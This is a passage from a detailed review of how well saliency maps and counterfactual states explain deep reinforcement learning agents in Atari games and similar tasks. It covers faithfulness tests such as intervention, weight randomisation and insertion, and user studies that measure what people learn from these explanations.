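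The results on realism are more informative. Gajcin and colleagues wrote down three rules that any real state must satisfy, for example that a station can't hold more bikes than it has room for. The states from the RACCER versions, which come from running the simulation, always satisfied the rules, while those from GANterfactual-RL did so 82% of the time. GANterfactual-RL's states also differed from the original state in about 69% of their features on average, compared with 31% for the original version of RACCER. A state with so many changes doesn't give an operator much idea of why the agent moved the bikes.

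These failures resemble the second submarine in Seaquest, but they are easier to catch because a program can reject any state in which a station holds too many bikes. Nobody has a short list of rules that every Seaquest frame must obey. RACCER avoids the problem but needs access to the simulation and a slow search for every explanation, and Gajcin and colleagues say that it struggles to scale to real systems. Their own test is a small step toward real systems, with five stations and no human users, so we don't yet know whether such explanations would help the people who run a bike-sharing scheme.

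## Tests of whether saliency maps are accurate

Most strategies that researchers have described from saliency maps are based on someone watching the maps and judging what the agent seems to be doing. Atrey and colleagues surveyed how often anyone checks these judgments. Among 90 papers, they found 11 that used saliency maps as evidence about an agent's behaviour and made 46 such claims in total.

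All 46 claims are based on the assumption that the agent focuses on the bright areas. Forty of them (87%) are also inferences about what the agent has learned or why it acts as it does. Researchers had tested only three of the claims with a further experiment. Eight of the 46, including the one about a "tunneling mode" in Breakout, come from Greydanus and colleagues, and none of the eight had been tested. Maier and colleagues note that Greydanus and colleagues verified their maps in only one case, where they already knew the answer because they had added pixels to the frame themselves.

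Annasamy and Sycara suspected that their Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised positions, so they put an extra pellet beside a path it had followed in training. The agent went past without eating it. They also turned a triangular formation of Space Invaders enemies upside down, and the agent kept shooting from the left as before and failed to clear them. Rupprecht and colleagues suspected that a Seaquest agent didn't understand its oxygen meter, so they ran several games and found that it mostly died of suffocation, not collisions.

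Some claims could not be tested even in principle. Zahavy and colleagues wrote that a Seaquest agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy. Atrey and colleagues ask what observation could show this to be false. They also suggest that such interpretations come easily because people learn a game by sorting its objects into kinds and working out what causes what, and tend to assume that the agent has done the same.

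### Pixels, game states and concepts

To test a claim about an agent, an experimenter has to change something and see what happens. Atrey and colleagues distinguish three kinds of change.

| Kind of change | Pixels | Game state | Concept being tested | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Change | Stays the same | Stays the same | Adding noise to the image |
| Semantics-preserving | Change | Changes | Stays the same | Mirroring the Breakout wall |
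| Fat-hand | Change | Changes | Changes | Moving the player to a new position |

The term "fat-hand" comes from research on causal inference and describes an intervention that accidentally changes more than the experimenter intended. For example, someone who wants to know whether an agent responds to one approaching enemy might move the player towards it. This also changes the player's position in the maze and its distance from every other enemy, so any change in the agent's behaviour could have several causes.

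Saliency methods mostly work by distorting the input. When Greydanus and colleagues blur the ball in Pong, they create a frame the game would never draw, while the ball's position in the console's memory stays the same. The result shows that the agent is sensitive to those pixels, but not that it has a concept of a ball. The network's response to an impossible frame may also be a poor guide to how it plays.

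Atrey and colleagues therefore change the game state itself and have the game render the new frame. They also propose a template for making claims specific enough to be falsified: a set of concepts X is salient, so the agent has learned a representation R, which results in behaviour B. The Breakout claim becomes "bricks are salient, so the agent has learned to identify a partly built tunnel, and therefore moves the paddle to hit the ball towards it". Since a trained agent's weights are fixed, the saliency should follow the concept if the experimenter moves it.

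They tested three claims of this form on A2C agents, one trained on Breakout and one on Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man. For each altered state, they made Jacobian, blur and object saliency maps.

### Moving the tunnel

In Breakout, the saliency map was bright at an unfinished tunnel through the wall. Atrey and colleagues shifted the whole pattern of bricks sideways, including the tunnel. If the agent aims at tunnels, the tunnel should have stayed about as bright. But it became dimmer when the bricks moved left and brighter when they moved right.

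The paddle was on the right at the time, so the agent might have been responding to the tunnel's position relative to the paddle. Moving the ball and paddle to the far left as well did not restore the original pattern. Mirroring the bricks, with or without the ball and paddle, did not produce a mirrored map either.

"Exploratory Not Explanatory: Counterfactual Analysis of Saliency Maps for Deep Reinforcement Learning" concludes that the brightness of the saliency map around a tunnel in Breakout depends heavily on location. The usual interpretation relies on timing, because the area lights up when a tunnel forms. But if tunnels usually form in the same part of the wall, watching more games would not show whether the brightness is due to the tunnel or its location.

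This is strong evidence against the claim that the agent aims at tunnels in general, but it is not evidence that the maps are inaccurate. The agent may have learned what to do about a gap in one particular place and nothing about gaps elsewhere, in which case an accurate map should change when the tunnel moves. Atrey and colleagues acknowledge that an agent's concepts may differ from those a person sees in the game. Their test compares only maps, so to find out whether the agent has a general concept of a tunnel, an experimenter would also need to measure where it sends the ball after the bricks have moved.

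### Changing the displayed score

In Amidar, the player moves along a network of paths and avoids enemies. The agent's maps were almost always bright over the player, as expected, but often just as bright over the displayed score. The agent may be using the score to keep track of where it is in a memorised route. This is possible because Amidar is deterministic, so the same moves always lead to the same score at the same moment.

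Atrey and colleagues altered the displayed score in four ways. They reset it to 0 every 5 to 20 time steps, replaced it with a random number between 1 and 200 at similar intervals, fixed it at one number for the whole game, or started it at 3,000 and made it count down. They ran 50 samples, recorded the first 1,000 time steps of each game, and measured the average saliency in a box around the score.

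The agent collected less reward under every alteration, usually because it died early, and some alterations reduced its reward more than others. But the saliency of the score hardly changed. For each alteration, the study then correlated the change in reward with the change in saliency.

| Alteration | Object saliency | Blur saliency | Jacobian saliency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset to 0 at intervals | 0.274 | −0.10 | not reported |
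| Random number at intervals | 0.142 | −0.02 | 0.281 |
| Fixed | 0.041 | −0.02 | 0.286 |
| Counting down | 0.119 | −0.09 | 0.261 |

Their main text describes all but one of the object-saliency correlations as statistically insignificant, but the p-values in their appendix show that only the correlation of 0.041 is insignificant. The correlations are all weak. Even for the largest in the column, 0.274, changes in saliency account for about 7.5% of the variation in how much reward the agent lost (0.274² ≈ 0.075).

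An analyst who saw only the maps could not have told the damaged games from the normal ones. This casts doubt on the idea that a steady bright patch means the agent is steadily using the information there. A saliency score measures how much the agent's outputs change when the display is blurred or removed, and the change can be the same size whether the display is correct or misleading.

The bright patch in the maps correctly suggested that the agent depended on the score, since altering the score made the agent play worse. But the maps could not show how the agent used the score or what would happen if the score changed.

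### Moving the enemies

In saliency maps of Amidar, enemies were sometimes bright and sometimes dark, and they seemed brighter when close to the player. A viewer would naturally infer that the agent has learned to spot nearby enemies and avoid them.

Atrey and colleagues first checked whether the impression was correct. For each of the five enemies, they compared its distance from the player with its object saliency over 1,000 recorded frames. The correlations ranged from −0.298 to 0.119. This check requires no control over the game and can rule out a claim before anyone designs an experiment.

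They report that the other two methods showed no relationship either. But in their figures for the blur method, the correlation was negative and highly significant for all five enemies, between −0.19 and −0.32, so closer enemies did tend to be somewhat brighter.

The experimenters then moved the enemies nearer to the player or farther away. The object-saliency correlations fell to between −0.063 and 0.039, and none was significant. With the blur method they ranged from −0.126 to 0.132, and only one was significant. The Jacobian maps didn't respond at all. So where brightness and distance were related in normal play, the relationship mostly disappeared once the experimenters controlled the distance. Something else probably caused the relationship, such as where in the maze the enemies and player tend to meet.

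The experiment doesn't show that the agent ignores enemies. The agent may have memorised a safe route, or it may react to an enemy in a particular corridor at any distance. Either strategy could keep it alive and make enemies bright in the saliency map without the agent judging how close they are.

### A faulty map or a faulty reading

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are "an exploratory tool rather than an explanatory tool". A researcher can use a map to come up with a hypothesis, but has to test it by other means. Atrey and colleagues began their own experiments by watching saliency videos, noting behaviour that was unusual, interesting or well known, and writing down hypotheses about it.

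We can't infer from their three failures how often claims from saliency maps are false, or that most of the 43 untested claims in the survey are wrong, because they tested only three claims on two agents and chose those claims partly for being striking. They also warn that repeated interventions would not work well on agents with a recurrent memory, such as those of Greydanus and colleagues, because such agents may memorise.

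Huber and colleagues, in their benchmark of saliency maps for Atari agents, raise a more basic problem. When a hypothesis fails, the map may have misrepresented the agent, or a person may have misread an accurate map. The tunnel experiment can't distinguish these because a person still has to interpret the map. Testing the map alone requires a measurement that doesn't depend on human interpretation.

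The benchmark provides two such measurements for five perturbation methods. Two of the methods, the blur method of Greydanus and colleagues and SARFA, were designed for agents. The other three come from image classification. Occlusion paints over one square patch at a time, usually in black, and records how far the chosen action's Q-value falls. RISE applies many random masks to the frame and scores a pixel highly if the Q-value tends to be high when that pixel is visible. LIME divides the frame into segments of similar colour, deletes different combinations of them, and fits a simple model that predicts the agent's output from the segments that remain. Huber and colleagues tried LIME with three ways of dividing the frame. They tested all the methods on DQN agents for Ms. Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout, using 1,000 states per game.

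### Randomising the network

A map that explains what an agent learned should change if the agent's learned weights are replaced with random numbers. Adebayo and colleagues tested maps for image classifiers this way and found that some gradient-based maps hardly changed. Huber and colleagues applied the test to agents. They randomised the weights of the output layer, then those of the next layer down as well, and so on, making a new map at each stage. They compared each new map with the original using three measures of image similarity, set up so that two unrelated random maps would score below 0.04 on average.

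Most methods passed the randomization test. The most important exception for Atari research was the blur method, whose maps stayed fairly similar after the output layer was randomized. That layer turns the agent's internal representation into a choice, so a map that barely depends on it can't explain much about the choice.

A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose that blurring a patch changes the agent's latent vector by Δz, and that the output layer has k actions and independent random weights with mean 0 and variance σ². The expected blur score is then

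½ × k × σ² × ‖Δz‖²

which depends on the patch only through the length of Δz. If blurring the ball changes a two-number latent vector by (2, −1) and blurring the score changes it by (0.2, 0.1), the squared lengths are 5 and 0.05. The ball should come out about 100 times as bright as the score, on average, under any such random weights. The map mostly reflects how far each patch moves the latent vector.

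With a method based on one action's Q-value, by contrast, the ball's brightness in the saliency map depends on the output layer's learned weights. If the chosen action's weights are (1, 2), blurring the ball changes that action's Q-value by 1 × 2 + 2 × (−1) = 0. If they are (1, −1), the change is 3.

Huber and colleagues tested this explanation by altering the blur method in two ways. Replacing the blur with black circles made little difference, but scoring only the action being explained, as occlusion does, made the maps much more dependent on the output layer. The fault was therefore in the scoring formula, which is easy to fix.

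LIME also scored badly on one of the three measures, which compares edges. Huber and colleagues think this is probably an artefact, because LIME divides a given frame into the same segments whatever the agent's weights are. The segment outlines therefore stay in place even when the colours inside them change.

A method that passes the randomisation test could still be misleading. Huber and colleagues use the test to identify methods that don't work at all, not to rank the rest.

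### Revealing the frame a few pixels at a time

Their other test, a kind called input degradation, measures fidelity more directly. If a map is accurate, the pixels it marks as most important should have the largest effect on the agent. One version, deletion, removes the most important pixels first and records how fast the agent's output falls. Huber and colleagues used the reverse, insertion, because they thought deletion was too similar to the way perturbation methods make their maps.

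The insertion test starts with a fully covered frame. At each step, it uncovers 84 pixels, about 1.2% of the frame, in the order given by the map, and records the agent's output. With a good map, the output rises early, so the area under the curve is large. A map of random numbers provides a baseline.

The experimenter has to choose what to cover the frame with and which output to record. Huber and colleagues ran the test once with black and once with random pixel values. As with object saliency, a Q-value can rise merely because the whole situation has improved. For example, uncovering an object might raise the Q-values of three actions from 10, 9 and 8 to 12, 11 and 10, leaving the differences between them unchanged.

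They therefore measured two quantities. The first is the chosen action's Q-value divided by its Q-value in the original frame, which tests whether a map captures the state's value. The second is the chosen action's Q-value minus the average Q-value over all actions. This estimates the action's advantage and tests whether the map captures the choice of action. In the example, the Q-value rises by 2 and the advantage stays at 1.

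Before the final comparison, Huber and colleagues tried 4,918 combinations of settings for the five methods and kept the best ones that took no more than three seconds per map. Researchers often adjust the settings by hand until a map looks reasonable, and Huber and colleagues warn that this can produce maps that are convincing but wrong.

The table gives the average area under the curve (higher is better) in Ms. Pac-Man. The column headings give the quantity measured and what covered the frame.

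| Method | State value, black | State value, random | Action, black | Action, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion with black | 3.08 | 0.54 | 1.23 | −0.52 |
| Occlusion with grey | 0.32 | 2.98 | −0.13 | 0.44 |
| Blur method | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.15 | −0.03 |
| SARFA with black | 0.83 | 0.76 | 1.70 | −0.74 |
| SARFA with blur | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.23 | 1.12 |
| RISE | 1.01 | 1.10 | 0.21 | −0.01 |
| Random map | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.06 | −0.22 |

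No method did well in every column. Occlusion with black was far ahead when the test also used black, but worse than a random map when the test used random pixels. With grey patches, the pattern reversed. SARFA also did best when its perturbation suited the test's. So a high score partly reflects a match between how the map was made and how it was tested. The scores also varied a lot from state to state; the 3.08, for example, has a standard deviation of 3.2.

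The blur method performed poorly. Across all four games, it beat the random map in all eight comparisons that used black, usually by a small margin, but lost to it in five of the eight that used random pixels. RISE was the most consistent method, though it was well behind the best method for each purpose. Breakout was an exception to most of these patterns, and LIME was ahead on most measures there.

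A general weakness of such tests is that their results depend on the choice of filler. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that when methods for explaining classifiers are ranked by insertion and deletion, the ranking is highly sensitive to the filler. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast scans, finds that the size of the perturbed regions and the choice of output also affect the result.

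### The state's value or the choice of action

The benchmark's most useful finding for someone reading a map is that occlusion was generally best at identifying what affected the state's value, and SARFA at identifying what affected the choice of action, except in Breakout.

In Ms. Pac-Man, every method except SARFA frequently highlighted the displayed score, while none of the SARFA maps that Huber and colleagues looked at did. The agent can use the score to estimate how much reward to expect, but a player doesn't need it to decide which way to turn. An occlusion map that highlights the score may therefore be accurate, but an analyst would be wrong to take the score as a reason for the move. This could also partly explain the bright score in Amidar, although altering the score there did harm the agent's play.

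Huber and colleagues conclude that none of the methods can identify in general which part of the frame was most relevant to a decision. Each shows something narrower. SARFA with black patches, used on a game with a black background, shows which objects' presence mattered to the choice of action, and occlusion with black patches shows which objects' presence mattered to the agent's evaluation of the state. Huber and colleagues advise researchers to decide what they want to know, then choose a method that shows it. The checklist in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) similarly requires anyone who publishes such scores to specify details including the output being explained, the unit being scored and the baseline used for comparison.

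### Maps trained to preserve the action

Zuo, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Why the Agent Made that Decision*, tested a different kind of accuracy, whether a saliency map marks everything the agent needs. If it does, the agent should choose the same action when it sees only the marked regions. To check this, they multiplied each frame by its saliency map, filled in the rest with the game's background colour, and counted how often the action stayed the same.

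VisionMask is a network trained to produce maps that pass this test, one for each action. Training rewards it when the marked regions lead the agent to the map's action, when the unmarked regions leave the agent undecided, and when the marked area is small.

| Method | Same action, Ms. Pac-Man (%) | Same action, Enduro (%) | Same action, Seaquest (%) | Insertion, Ms. Pac-Man (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
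| Blur method | 46.1 | 27.4 | 44.6 | 14.2 |
| SARFA | 42.4 | 27.9 | 44.8 | 15.6 |
| RISE | 92.6 | 90.3 | 92.0 | 45.7 |
| VisionMask | 98.7 | 98.7 | 99.6 | 62.8 |

The gap is large, but testing whether the agent keeps the same action favours some methods. VisionMask was trained on almost exactly this objective, whereas the blur method was not designed to produce a mask. RISE does well partly because its maps are nearly uniform. In Ms. Pac-Man, it scored 0.59% on a measure of how concentrated the map is, against 57.4% for the blur method. A nearly uniform map hides no part of the screen much more than another, so the agent would be expected to act the same way, but such a map also gives an analyst little information.

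Insertion is a fairer comparison because it uses only the order of the pixels. VisionMask had the best insertion score in all six environments, though in a driving simulator it only narrowly beat SARFA, 25.8% to 25.6%. Its score also depends on the filler. In Super Mario Bros., it was 67.5% with the background colour and 51.7% with black.

Trained maps may also be inaccurate because the mask network learns by adjusting its output until the agent chooses the desired action. It could find shapes that push the agent towards that action without marking what the agent relies on in the full frame. Zuo and colleagues don't rule this out, but in one of their examples, removing the plant that the map highlighted made Mario jump right instead of moving left, as one would expect if the agent had been avoiding the plant.

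### Atari graphics and the lack of a known answer

Atari games may make saliency maps look more accurate than they are. *Feature salience* (2026) argues that methods for explaining image models may respond to whatever stands out visually, whether or not it is informative. In Atari games, the important objects often stand out because they contrast sharply with a plain background. A method that only detected conspicuous objects would therefore highlight the ball and the paddle, and an analyst would probably find the result convincing. Randomising the agent's weights helps to expose such a method, because it would still highlight the same objects.

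All of these tests are indirect because nobody knows the true reasons for an agent's decisions. Maier and colleagues instead built a complex system whose workings are completely known. They rewrote the Atari console as a program through which gradients can flow. Its memory and screen matched those of a standard emulator exactly on all 64 games they tested.

The first demonstration shows that gradients can be misleading. In Space Invaders, the joystick moves the player's cannon, so it affects the screen. But the derivative of the screen with respect to the joystick is zero everywhere, because the cannon's position passes through a whole-number index that a tiny change in the input doesn't alter. A saliency map made from this derivative would wrongly indicate that the joystick has no effect. Replacing the index with a smoothed version put all of the saliency on the cannon, with the correct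 signs for left and right.

Here an experimenter can know for certain which of the two maps is right. Maier and colleagues have so far explained only the console, though, and they say their system is not yet a benchmark. It contains no learned agent, so it can't yet show which saliency method is best for explaining one.

### Testing predictions from the maps

Researchers can also accept that a map might be misleading and test whether it predicts the agent's behaviour. Beylier and colleagues designed their study of relevance during training with the criticisms by Atrey and colleagues in mind. They compared agents and stages of training on a fixed set of frames, because a method that only highlights edges would give the same result for every agent. Most importantly, they then tested the agents' behaviour.

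One experiment recoloured the bricks in Breakout, and only the value-based agents failed. Changes to the score display and the wall covered a similar number of pixels but were harmless, so the size of the change can't explain the failure. In Atrey and colleagues' terms, recolouring is a distortion because it leaves the game state the same. The result shows that the value-based agents depend on how the bricks look, but not that they have a concept of a brick or a tunnel.

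Beylier and colleagues ran another test with their versions of Pong. Besides the version with an unrewarded second ball, they built one that rewarded the agent for hitting that ball. For agents trained on this version, the second ball had more relevance than the original ball. The researchers then put 20 agents from each version through 100 trials in which they could reach either ball but not both. The agents mostly went for the ball with more relevance, and swapping the balls' colours made no difference.

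One could have predicted much of this from the rewards alone. The version with the unrewarded ball is more informative, because the agents sometimes went for that ball anyway, as the maps suggested.

They also studied a simulated human arm that presses one of four coloured buttons. The agents relied more on the sensed position of the arm than on vision. Beylier and colleagues suspected that the agents could learn where to reach without looking because the buttons never moved. They trained new agents with buttons that shifted at random, and these agents gave the buttons significantly more relevance (p = 0.009). This supports their explanation, but the new agents did much worse, with an average score of −4.5 against 76.4 for the original agents, so the two groups also differ in skill. Moving the buttons for the original agents would have tested the suspicion more directly.

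The approach requires someone to label the objects in advance, and Beylier and colleagues note that relations such as distance and speed are harder to label than objects. The claim that an Amidar agent watches for nearby enemies is about distance, so adding up the relevance of each enemy would not be enough to test it.

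## What people learn from the visualisations

An accurate saliency map may still teach its reader nothing about the agent. To find out what people learn, researchers ask them a question about an agent, show them the visualisations, and check their answers. Few researchers do this. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of 74 papers on explaining reinforcement learning agents, 16 of which included a user study.

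Many studies only ask people how clear or satisfying they found an explanation. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, argue that such ratings record people's opinions of an explanation, not whether it works. They recommend questions with a checkable answer, such as what the agent will do next or which of several goals it is pursuing. Results depend heavily on how hard the question is, and people have done best when they only had to say which of two agents was defective.

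### Spotting a defective agent

The first test of this kind used agents that Greydanus and colleagues had trained to copy an expert's moves from labelled examples rather than rewards. Each frame had extra pixels at the top, which encoded the expert's move for some agents and random values for the control agents. The first group could copy the expert from these "hint pixels" alone, while the control agents had to learn from the rest of the screen. Training stopped after 3 million frames, when all the agents scored at least as well as the human reference player. In Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders, the saliency maps clearly distinguished the two groups.

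In one survey, 31 students at Oregon State University watched videos of a hint-reading agent and a control agent playing Breakout, answered questions, watched the same videos with saliency maps added, and answered again. Without maps, 11 students (35.5%) correctly said that the control agent had the more robust strategy, 15 chose the hint-reading agent, and 5 could not tell. With maps, 18 (58.1%) chose correctly, 8 chose the hint-reading agent, and 5 could not tell.

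The students also said which piece of visual information each agent mainly used. Before seeing the maps, 67.7% thought the hint-reading agent used the ball. Afterwards, 67.7% named the hint pixels. Some still chose the ball because the map sometimes highlighted both the ball and the hint pixels.

The survey was small and had no group that watched the plain videos twice, so some of the improvement could come from a second look. The final result is also only moderate evidence that the students did better than guessing. If the 26 who picked an agent had each tossed a coin, there would be about a 4% chance of 18 or more being right.

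Olson and colleagues ran a larger study with a flaw that was harder to spot. Their Space Invaders agent could not see its own ship. Most of the flaws they tried first were unsuitable. An agent that saw only half the screen played only in that half, and one that could not see bullets hid under the barriers, so anyone watching could tell that something was wrong. Hiding the barriers made no difference because the agent learned where they were. The agent that could not see its ship needed 160 million game steps of training but reached almost the same average score as the normal agent.

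The 60 participants were not experts in machine learning. They played Space Invaders for five minutes and watched one full game by each agent. The researchers told them that one agent had a sensor malfunction, and asked which one it was and whether that agent was blind to the aliens, the bullets, the ship or the barriers. Each participant then examined 20 moments of play, ten per agent, and ticked the objects that the agent seemed to pay attention to. For each moment, half the participants saw a generated counterfactual state, and the other half saw the nearest real frame in which the agent had acted differently. Both groups also saw the changes highlighted. Finally, they saw a chart of their own ticks and answered the original questions again.

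| Explanation (30 people each) | Correct agent, before | Correct agent, after | Wrong agent, after | Can't tell, after | Correct flaw, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual states | 17 | 27 | 2 | 1 | 18 |
| Nearest real frames | 19 | 14 | 9 | 7 | 5 |

Nobody in either group identified the flaw from the videos alone. Random guessing would identify both the agent and the flaw 12.5% of the time. Five people (17%) identified both with real frames, barely better than chance, compared with 60% of those who saw counterfactual states.

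The second group makes this study much more convincing than the survey of 31 students. Both groups spent extra time on the task and saw a chart of their ticks, but only the group shown counterfactual states improved. Olson and colleagues partly attribute the other group's confusion to the irrelevant changes in the real frames.

Some of the reported statistics are confusing, though. For the group with counterfactual states, Olson and colleagues give a p-value of 0.0011 in one place and 10⁻⁹ in another for what appears to be the same improvement. They also write that the group with real frames became significantly better at identifying the flawed agent (p = 0.0009), although it gave fewer correct answers than before. A chi-square test that uses the earlier answers as expected counts gives almost exactly that p-value, but most of the change it detects is the rise in "can't tell" answers from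 2 to 7. The main result still holds under the simplest test, which compares the two groups at the end. The group with counterfactual states had 27 correct answers out of 30 and the group with real frames had 14 out of 30, which gives p ≈ 0.0003.

The generator for the flawed agent used a higher λ, the setting that controls how strongly a counterfactual state changes, so the two agents' pictures may have looked different for a reason unrelated to the flaw. This could have helped people pick the flawed agent, but it can't easily explain why so many of them correctly named the ship.

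Olson and colleagues also asked a separate group of 30 people to rate how real frames of Space Invaders looked, from 1 (completely fake) to 6 (completely real). Each person saw 30 frames in random order. Ten came from the game, ten were counterfactual states from the full method, and ten came from a simplified generator that redrew frames directly from the agent's latent representation. The real frames averaged 4.97, the counterfactual states 4.00 and the simplified generator's frames 1.93. The difference of almost a point between the real frames and the counterfactual states was not statistically significant (p = 0.458), but this does not show that people found the two equally realistic. In the flaw study, people still learned more from the counterfactual states than from perfectly realistic frames. For that task, it mattered more that the altered frame was close to the original than that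 it looked real.

### Predicting the next move

A person who understands an agent should be able to predict what it will do. Iyer and colleagues tested this with 40 people, using object saliency maps of Ms. Pac-Man that shade each object to show whether it raises or lowers the agent's expected reward.

An initial experiment tested whether people could connect the maps with the game at all. Participants watched a five-second clip and judged whether three saliency maps came from it. Half the time the maps came from another clip, in which Ms. Pac-Man was in the same part of the maze but moved differently. Participants were right 61.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Their accuracy rose from 56.5% in the first half of the trials to 65.5% in the second, so they could learn to read the maps to some extent, but not easily.

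In the prediction task, the clip stopped just before an important move. Half the participants saw the last three frames as ordinary screenshots, and the other half saw them as saliency maps. The saliency map group predicted 58.0% of the moves correctly and the screenshot group 56.5%, which is not a significant difference.

The average covers large differences between situations. In one test, Ms. Pac-Man could turn left towards a cherry or continue down towards some dots. Three quarters of the people with screenshots expected her to go for the cherry, as a human player might, whereas 60% of those with maps correctly predicted that she would continue down. In another test, the people with screenshots did better. The comparison was somewhat unfair because the maps replaced the screenshots, so people with maps could not see the walls or easily identify the objects.

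*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) reports a more carefully controlled study with 124 people. None had studied computer science or taken an AI course, but 78% had played at least ten hours of strategy games. The researchers built a simple strategy game with 14 decision points. At each one, the agent must attack an object in one of the map's four quadrants. Participants predicted each attack, then saw what the agent did and an explanation of it.

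The explanations came from saliency maps, from reward bars, or from both, and a control group received none. Reward bars divide the Q-value of an action into parts, one for each type of reward:

Q(s, a) = Σ_c Q_c(s, a)

Here c is a type of reward, such as destroying an enemy fort or damaging a friendly one. Suppose that attacking the first quadrant has a Q-value of 70 (+100 for an enemy fort and −30 for expected damage to friends), and that attacking the second has a Q-value of 55 (+60 and −5). The totals show only that the agent prefers the first attack, while the bars also show that it accepts more damage to friends for a larger gain. The saliency maps showed how much each bar depended on each object's properties, such as its health or whether it was a friend. The researchers described these maps to participants as "like where the eyeballs of the AI fall".

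No explanation was best at every decision point, and participants' predictions did not improve over the session. At four points, at least 75% of the control group predicted correctly without any help. When people found the agent's action counterintuitive, every group did worse than the 25% expected from guessing. At one point, 77% of the participants were wrong, mostly because they expected the agent to attack a weak or threatening tank, but it attacked a fort.

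At three decision points, the group with both explanations had the lowest accuracy and the control group had the highest. Some participants tried to use everything they had seen, while control participants applied a simple rule, such as attacking the enemy with the lowest health, which happened to be right. The group with both explanations ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined. A longer account of the study, *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020), describes the mental effort of using both explanations as disproportionately high.

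### Identifying a strategy

At the end of the session, Anderson and colleagues also asked the participants to describe how the agent made its decisions. They scored each answer on four basic ideas, such as that the agent tries to maximise its score, and made small adjustments for further insights and errors. Only the group that saw both saliency maps and reward bars scored significantly higher than the control group (p = 0.005). Across all four groups, people who had seen reward bars scored higher than those who had not (p = 0.012), while the advantage from saliency maps was weaker (p = 0.086).

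Reward bars and saliency maps helped people notice different things. The agent had a defect that the researchers called paranoia: it expected penalties for damaging its friends even when it was attacking enemies. It had learned to expect them while still making random moves, some of which hit friendly units. Only eight participants noticed this defect, and all eight had seen reward bars. A large negative bar makes the mistaken expectation fairly plain, which a heatmap can't do. Saliency maps seemed to help people see that the agent behaved differently when it was about to die. Of the 15 people who mentioned this, ten had seen the maps.

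Huber and colleagues tested whether counterfactual states can reveal an agent's strategy. They used their three Pac-Man agents, which had different rewards (the normal score, power pills and survival). None of the agents was defective, so participants could not succeed by looking for an object that an agent ignored.

The study recruited 90 people online and kept 81. For each agent, participants saw five important moments of play, picked automatically, along with the action the agent took. A control group saw only these. The other two groups could also move a slider that turned each frame into a counterfactual state, generated by Olson and colleagues' method for one group and by GANterfactual-RL for the other. Participants then chose up to two objects from a list of six as the most important to the agent's strategy. They earned a point for each agent if they picked the right object and no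 wrong one, and selecting Pac-Man did not affect the score. With three agents, the maximum was 3 points, and choosing at random among the possible answers would earn about 0.29 on average.

The control group averaged 0.80 points, the group with Olson and colleagues' method 1.18, and the group with GANterfactual-RL 1.65. The GANterfactual-RL group scored significantly higher than the control group (p = 0.001) and the Olson group (p = 0.038), but still earned only slightly more than half of the available points.

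The comparison between the control group and the older method is harder to interpret because Huber and colleagues ran a one-sided test of whether the control group did better. They expected the older method's pictures to mislead people, since the pictures usually failed to produce the intended action. The test gave p = 0.953. The opposite one-sided test would have given about 0.05, and a two-sided test about 0.09. The older method may therefore have helped, but the study did not set out to test this. Huber and colleagues nevertheless write that its counterfactual states improved understanding.

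The exclusions are another reason for some caution. Huber and colleagues kept all 30 people in the control group but only 23 of the 30 in the GANterfactual-RL group. One reason for exclusion was never looking at the counterfactual states, which could not apply to the control group. This may have left more diligent people in the GANterfactual-RL group, which also had the most positive attitude to AI. The true effect may be somewhat smaller than the averages suggest.

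Understanding the agents' strategies better did not help people choose between them. For each pair of agents, participants chose which should play for them to score more points and which to survive longer, and neither kind of counterfactual state significantly improved their choices. Choosing well also requires knowledge of the game. The agent rewarded for survival lasted about 6,490 steps on average but scored only 944 points, whereas the agent trained on the normal score lasted 708 steps and scored 2,036. Huber and colleagues suggest that people tend to assume an agent that survives longer will score more, which was false here. An earlier study that added saliency maps to policy summaries also found no improvement on this kind of choice.

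### Identifying a goal

Towers and colleagues asked people to name an agent's goal directly. They trained Ms. Pac-Man agents with four different rewards: for eating dots, for eating energy pills and the ghosts they make edible, for surviving, and for losing a life as quickly as possible. They included the last goal, which makes no sense to a human player, because a person debugging an agent also needs to recognise irrational behaviour.

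In each question, participants saw an explanation of an agent's decision in one situation, then chose the agent's goal from the four possible goals. Each of the 100 participants answered four questions for each of four kinds of explanation, which gave 400 answers per kind. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

Saliency maps made with SARFA, which show what influenced the choice of the next action, led to 22.5% correct answers. With 400 answers, that is too close to the 25% expected from guessing to show that the maps misled people overall, but they didn't help. A sentence describing the agent's next action gave 28.7%, and a summary of the rewards the agent expected over its next 40 steps gave 34.9%. A video of what the agent did in a similar situation during training worked best, with 53.0%.

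With the expected rewards, people recognised the agent trying to lose a life 50.5% of the time, because it was the only one with negative rewards, but they did little better than chance on the other three goals. With the description of the next action, they did well only on the survival goal (46.5%), but they chose that answer most often whatever the agent's real goal was. With the video, they scored well above chance on every goal, from 40.5% for eating dots to 69.3% for energy pills and ghosts.

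With the SARFA maps, the most common answer was wrong for all four goals. For example, people most often thought the agent trying to lose a life was eating dots. Towers and colleagues suggest that a saliency map can reveal a goal only if the network relies on the features a person thinks matter for that goal, and that otherwise people will consistently pick a wrong goal.

The video may have had an unfair advantage because it shows the agent playing, so people may have recognised the goal from that behaviour alone. No group saw an ordinary clip of the agent, so the study can't separate the benefit of finding a similar situation from the benefit of watching the agent for longer. Towers and colleagues also report that some participants found the explanations or the task confusing, and that the agents sometimes played badly for their own goals. Both problems would lower accuracy, though they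 affected all four kinds of explanation.

### Confidence, satisfaction and accuracy

Participants in this study also rated their confidence in each answer on a five-point scale. The table combines the top two ratings, "confident" and "very confident". The last column gives participants' average rating, from 1 to 5, of how well they felt each explanation helped them understand the agent's goal.

| Explanation | Share of answers given confidently | Accuracy of those answers | Rating for understanding |
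|---|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar situation | 68% | 57% | 3.56 |
| Expected future rewards | 45% | 37% | 3.01 |
| Next action in words | 55% | 28% | 3.50 |
| SARFA map | 47% | 24% | 3.23 |

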